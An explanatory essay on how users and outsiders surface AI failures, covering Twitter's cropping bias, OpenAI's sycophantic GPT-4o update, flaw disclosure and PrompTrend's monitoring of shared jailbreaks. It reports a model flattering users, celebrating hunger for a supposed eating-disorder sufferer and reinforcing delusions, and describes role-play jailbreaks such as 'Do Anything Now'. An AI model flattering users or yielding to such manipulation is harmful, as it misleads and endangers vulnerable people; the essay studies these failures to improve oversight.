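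The analytical work and the publicity also tended to come from different people. Seven of the ten most frequent posters in the cropping case had a technical or research background. The people whose tweets received the most likes and shares usually had many more followers than the frequent posters, and in three of the four cases only one account was in the top ten for both number of posts and likes and shares.

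Publicity seems to have influenced the outcome more than evidence did. Portrait AI attracted more than ten times as many tweets with evidence as the Apple Card, but the Apple Card had famous critics and an official investigation, while Portrait AI had no celebrity critics and little press coverage. Portrait AI's developer added an apology to the app's description and promised a fix, which had not arrived when Li and colleagues wrote. The comparison overstates the effort users put into examining Portrait AI, since many who posted portraits were just sharing them for fun. Still, a developer that responds only to public outcry will miss well-documented failures that get little publicity.

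### Twitter's image cropping

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that Twitter's previews kept showing his face and cutting out a Black colleague's, even after he swapped their positions. Twitter was using an algorithm to choose which part of a large picture to display. Other users started testing the algorithm. In a popular test, Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell appeared at opposite ends of a tall image, so the preview had room for only one of them. The preview showed McConnell regardless of which man was at the top.

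Users improved on each other's tests. One pointed out that the algorithm might be responding to smiles or glasses, and suggested lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's. Another wrote a program to post pairs of Black and white men systematically. The number of tweets peaked three days after Madland's first.

These tests gave Twitter good reason to investigate, but they couldn't measure the bias. If 1,000 people each tried ten pairs of faces on an algorithm with no racial preference, about 55 of them would see it choose the white face at least eight times, and they would be the most likely to post their results. If the algorithm actually chose the white face 55% of the time, a tester would need nearly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at 5% significance. Users collectively posted enough results to reach that number, but a reliable estimate would have required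 an unselected set.

Twitter apologised and, on 1 October, explained that the algorithm predicted where people were likely to look. The company had tested it before and now acknowledged shortcomings in its method. The users' findings prompted Twitter researchers led by Kyra Yee to measure statistically how differently the algorithm treated racial and gender groups. In May 2021, Twitter stopped cropping pictures automatically and let people preview them before posting.

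The bias bounty followed in July 2021, when Twitter published the cropping code and invited people to look for further harms in a competition at DEF CON. Entrants found several problems besides the racial bias, and Twitter's researchers concluded that a professional audit can't foresee everything. But these entrants had much better access than the users who had started the investigation, because they could run the code as often as they liked. Twitter also risked less than most developers would, since it had already removed the algorithm from its product.

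In this case, an ordinary user noticed the failure, a crowd made it hard to ignore, company researchers measured it, and skilled outsiders with access to the code searched for other failures. This shows how these kinds of review can complement each other, though the process took a year and anyone could see the original failure in a picture.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users also forced OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's review.

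The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

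Before release, OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
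- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than a few testers' unease and began the release on Thursday 24 April.

Users soon complained about GPT-4o's flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a worse example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger. This user was testing how far the flattery would go, much as a red-teamer would.

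On Sunday night, OpenAI responded to user feedback and its own monitoring by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users could approve of the update in a trial and then reject it in public because the trial measured average satisfaction, which can be high even when a few people complain loudly. Suppose that 5% of users found the flattery disturbing and one in 5,000 of those complained publicly. A trial with 10,000 people would include 500 disturbed users and probably produce no complaints. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, which at the same rates would produce 5,000 complaints. Ratings of single answers are also weak evidence of what months of flattery do to someone. In its first post on the problem, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted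 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's own testers noticed something before anyone outside did, though the case is often told as a success for users. They lacked a test to back up their impression and the authority to delay the release. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the figures look good, to test for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

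Restoring the old version didn't solve the wider problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit, found that ChatGPT-4o often reinforced delusions. ChatGPT-5 did better on many measures but was still sycophantic, and neither model pushed back much. The researchers also got different results from the chat product and the programming interface, even when the model was nominally the same. Testers who use only the programming interface may therefore miss behaviour that ordinary users see every day.

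### What users don't report

Flattery can be worse than an unreported failure, because people who enjoy it may give it a thumbs-up. These ratings make the failure look like an improvement, and the developer may train the model on them, as happened with GPT-4o. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is probably among the least likely to complain, because she thinks the chatbot is right. Her family might recognise the problem, but they may never see the conversations.

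Users also can't report errors they don't recognise, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, seven participants who thought search results should reflect reality assumed that the results were accurate, and some then drew conclusions about the world from them. One saw mostly women in the pictures for a job and concluded that women dominate the field. If the pictures were misleading, she was unlikely to notice, because her belief about the field came from them. Users can most easily report errors that contradict something they already know or that soon have visible consequences, such as a program crash.

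Some of the people an AI system harms never use it. Li and colleagues cite software that assesses housing applicants, predicts risks to children or directs police patrols. The people most affected often can't test these systems and may not know they exist. A rejected housing applicant has a strong private stake in correcting a mistake but, like the Javanese road workers, can act only if she knows there is something to contest.

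More visibility would help in such cases. Li and colleagues mention a tool that made Facebook's algorithm easier to test by showing users which of their friends' posts it had left out of their feeds. A landlord or bank could similarly tell applicants that it had used an AI system and show them what the system had produced about them. Applicants could then notice some failures that are now hidden from them, though each would still see only her own case.

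Even when users do see a failure, the volunteer's dilemma gives them a reason to leave the report to somebody else.

### Reporting channels and duplicates

A thumbs-down takes almost no effort, but the developer can't tell from it whether the answer was false, rude or just too long. A detailed form is more useful but will put off more people. When private channels fail, users turn to public ones. Li and colleagues describe YouTube creators who suspected that the site was denying advertising income to videos with LGBTQ content and went to Twitter after YouTube didn't respond.

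Discussion of each of the four cases on Twitter was scattered over at least 883 separate conversations, so people could easily repeat a test without knowing that someone else had already done it. Li and colleagues recommend tools that collect the explanations, and the evidence for and against each one, in one place.

For failures that are visible only in aggregate, such a tool should group and count similar reports rather than discard duplicates. A bug bounty can reject the second report of a software flaw because one report is enough to fix it, but a hundred reports of unequal credit limits are much more informative than one if they come from different people. Ideally, the developer would also collect cases in which nothing went wrong. Without them, the reports will have the same problem as the cropping tests, where people were more likely to post striking results.

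Companies also have little reason to tell others about failures they learn of. Avin and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because a developer that publishes its incidents risks its reputation while competitors stay silent. They suggest that developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require companies to share them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, was already collecting incidents from public sources and developers in its AI Incident Database.

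### Legal protection and coordinated disclosure

Outsiders who investigate a failure thoroughly face risks that casual users don't. They may need to send thousands of similar queries or ask for forbidden content, and either can break the terms of use. The Twitter user who posted pairs of faces automatically could easily have looked like a spammer. A researcher who fears a lawsuit or losing her account may stop at the first suspicious result instead of collecting enough evidence to prove the failure.

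In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a system for coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled partly on software security. It would include a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers could reproduce and sort reports more easily. They also called on developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who do research in good faith and follow the rules. Because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, they proposed shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it might affect.

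The safe harbour would help skilled outsiders most. An ordinary user who finds a wrong answer hasn't broken any rules, so she doesn't need protection. She would benefit from a single place to send her report, especially if she doesn't know which company's model the product uses. Neither measure would help with failures that users enjoy or can't recognise.

The bounties developers ran in 2026 match only part of this proposal. The public ones exclude jailbreaks, and the secrecy of the private ones makes it hard for entrants to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

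### Watching online communities

Many people who find a way around a model's safeguards don't want it fixed, so they share it with each other instead of reporting it. Developers can learn from these posts. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system that monitors Reddit, GitHub, Discord and Twitter for such techniques. It filters posts by keyword, then uses a language model to assess whether each remaining post describes a real weakness. On Reddit, it prioritizes threads with many comments relative to their votes.

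Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 vulnerabilities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological manipulation, such as drawing a model into a role-play, worked much better than technical tricks. More capable models were sometimes more vulnerable, and techniques that worked on one model often failed on another. In Gray Swan's later contest, by contrast, many attacks that broke the strongest model also worked on others. The results may differ because contestants were attacking agents and had a reason to look for powerful techniques.

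This kind of monitoring can give developers early warning. Gasmi and colleagues note that people had widely shared and refined the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, which tells a model to play a character without rules, well before researchers formally analysed it. But they go too far when they call psychological manipulation the dominant threat to current models. Their sample contains only what people chose to post in the places the researchers watched, and anyone can write a role-play prompt, whereas technical attacks take more skill. A criminal with a valuable technique would also have good reason to keep it private.

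The keywords also limit the search. A system that searches for security terms will find jailbreaks but will probably miss a user's complaint that her chatbot has started agreeing with everything she says. A developer could look for such complaints too, but would have to separate them from a huge number of routine complaints.

### Only noticed failures become cases

All the cases in this literature began with somebody noticing a failure, and Li and colleagues also chose theirs partly because they were visible. A collection of such cases would show users succeeding every time even if they noticed only one failure in ten. These cases therefore support the claim that users sometimes find what experts miss, but they can't show how often.

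The selection of cases also favours failures that fit into a screenshot, such as a cropped face or an absurd compliment, because people can share them and journalists can print them. A slightly wrong dose or a small bias in hiring is less likely to become a case, even if it does more harm. Failures that paid testers found and fixed before release are missing too, which makes experts look worse compared with users than they are.

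A developer could correct for this by having experts review a random sample of conversations, with users' consent, and record every failure they find, then checking how many of those failures the users had reported. If users had reported 30% of the offensive answers but only 1% of the factual errors, the developer would know that it could rely on complaints to find offensive answers but had to pay people to look for factual errors. The review would still miss errors that the experts didn't recognise and harm that occurred outside the conversations.
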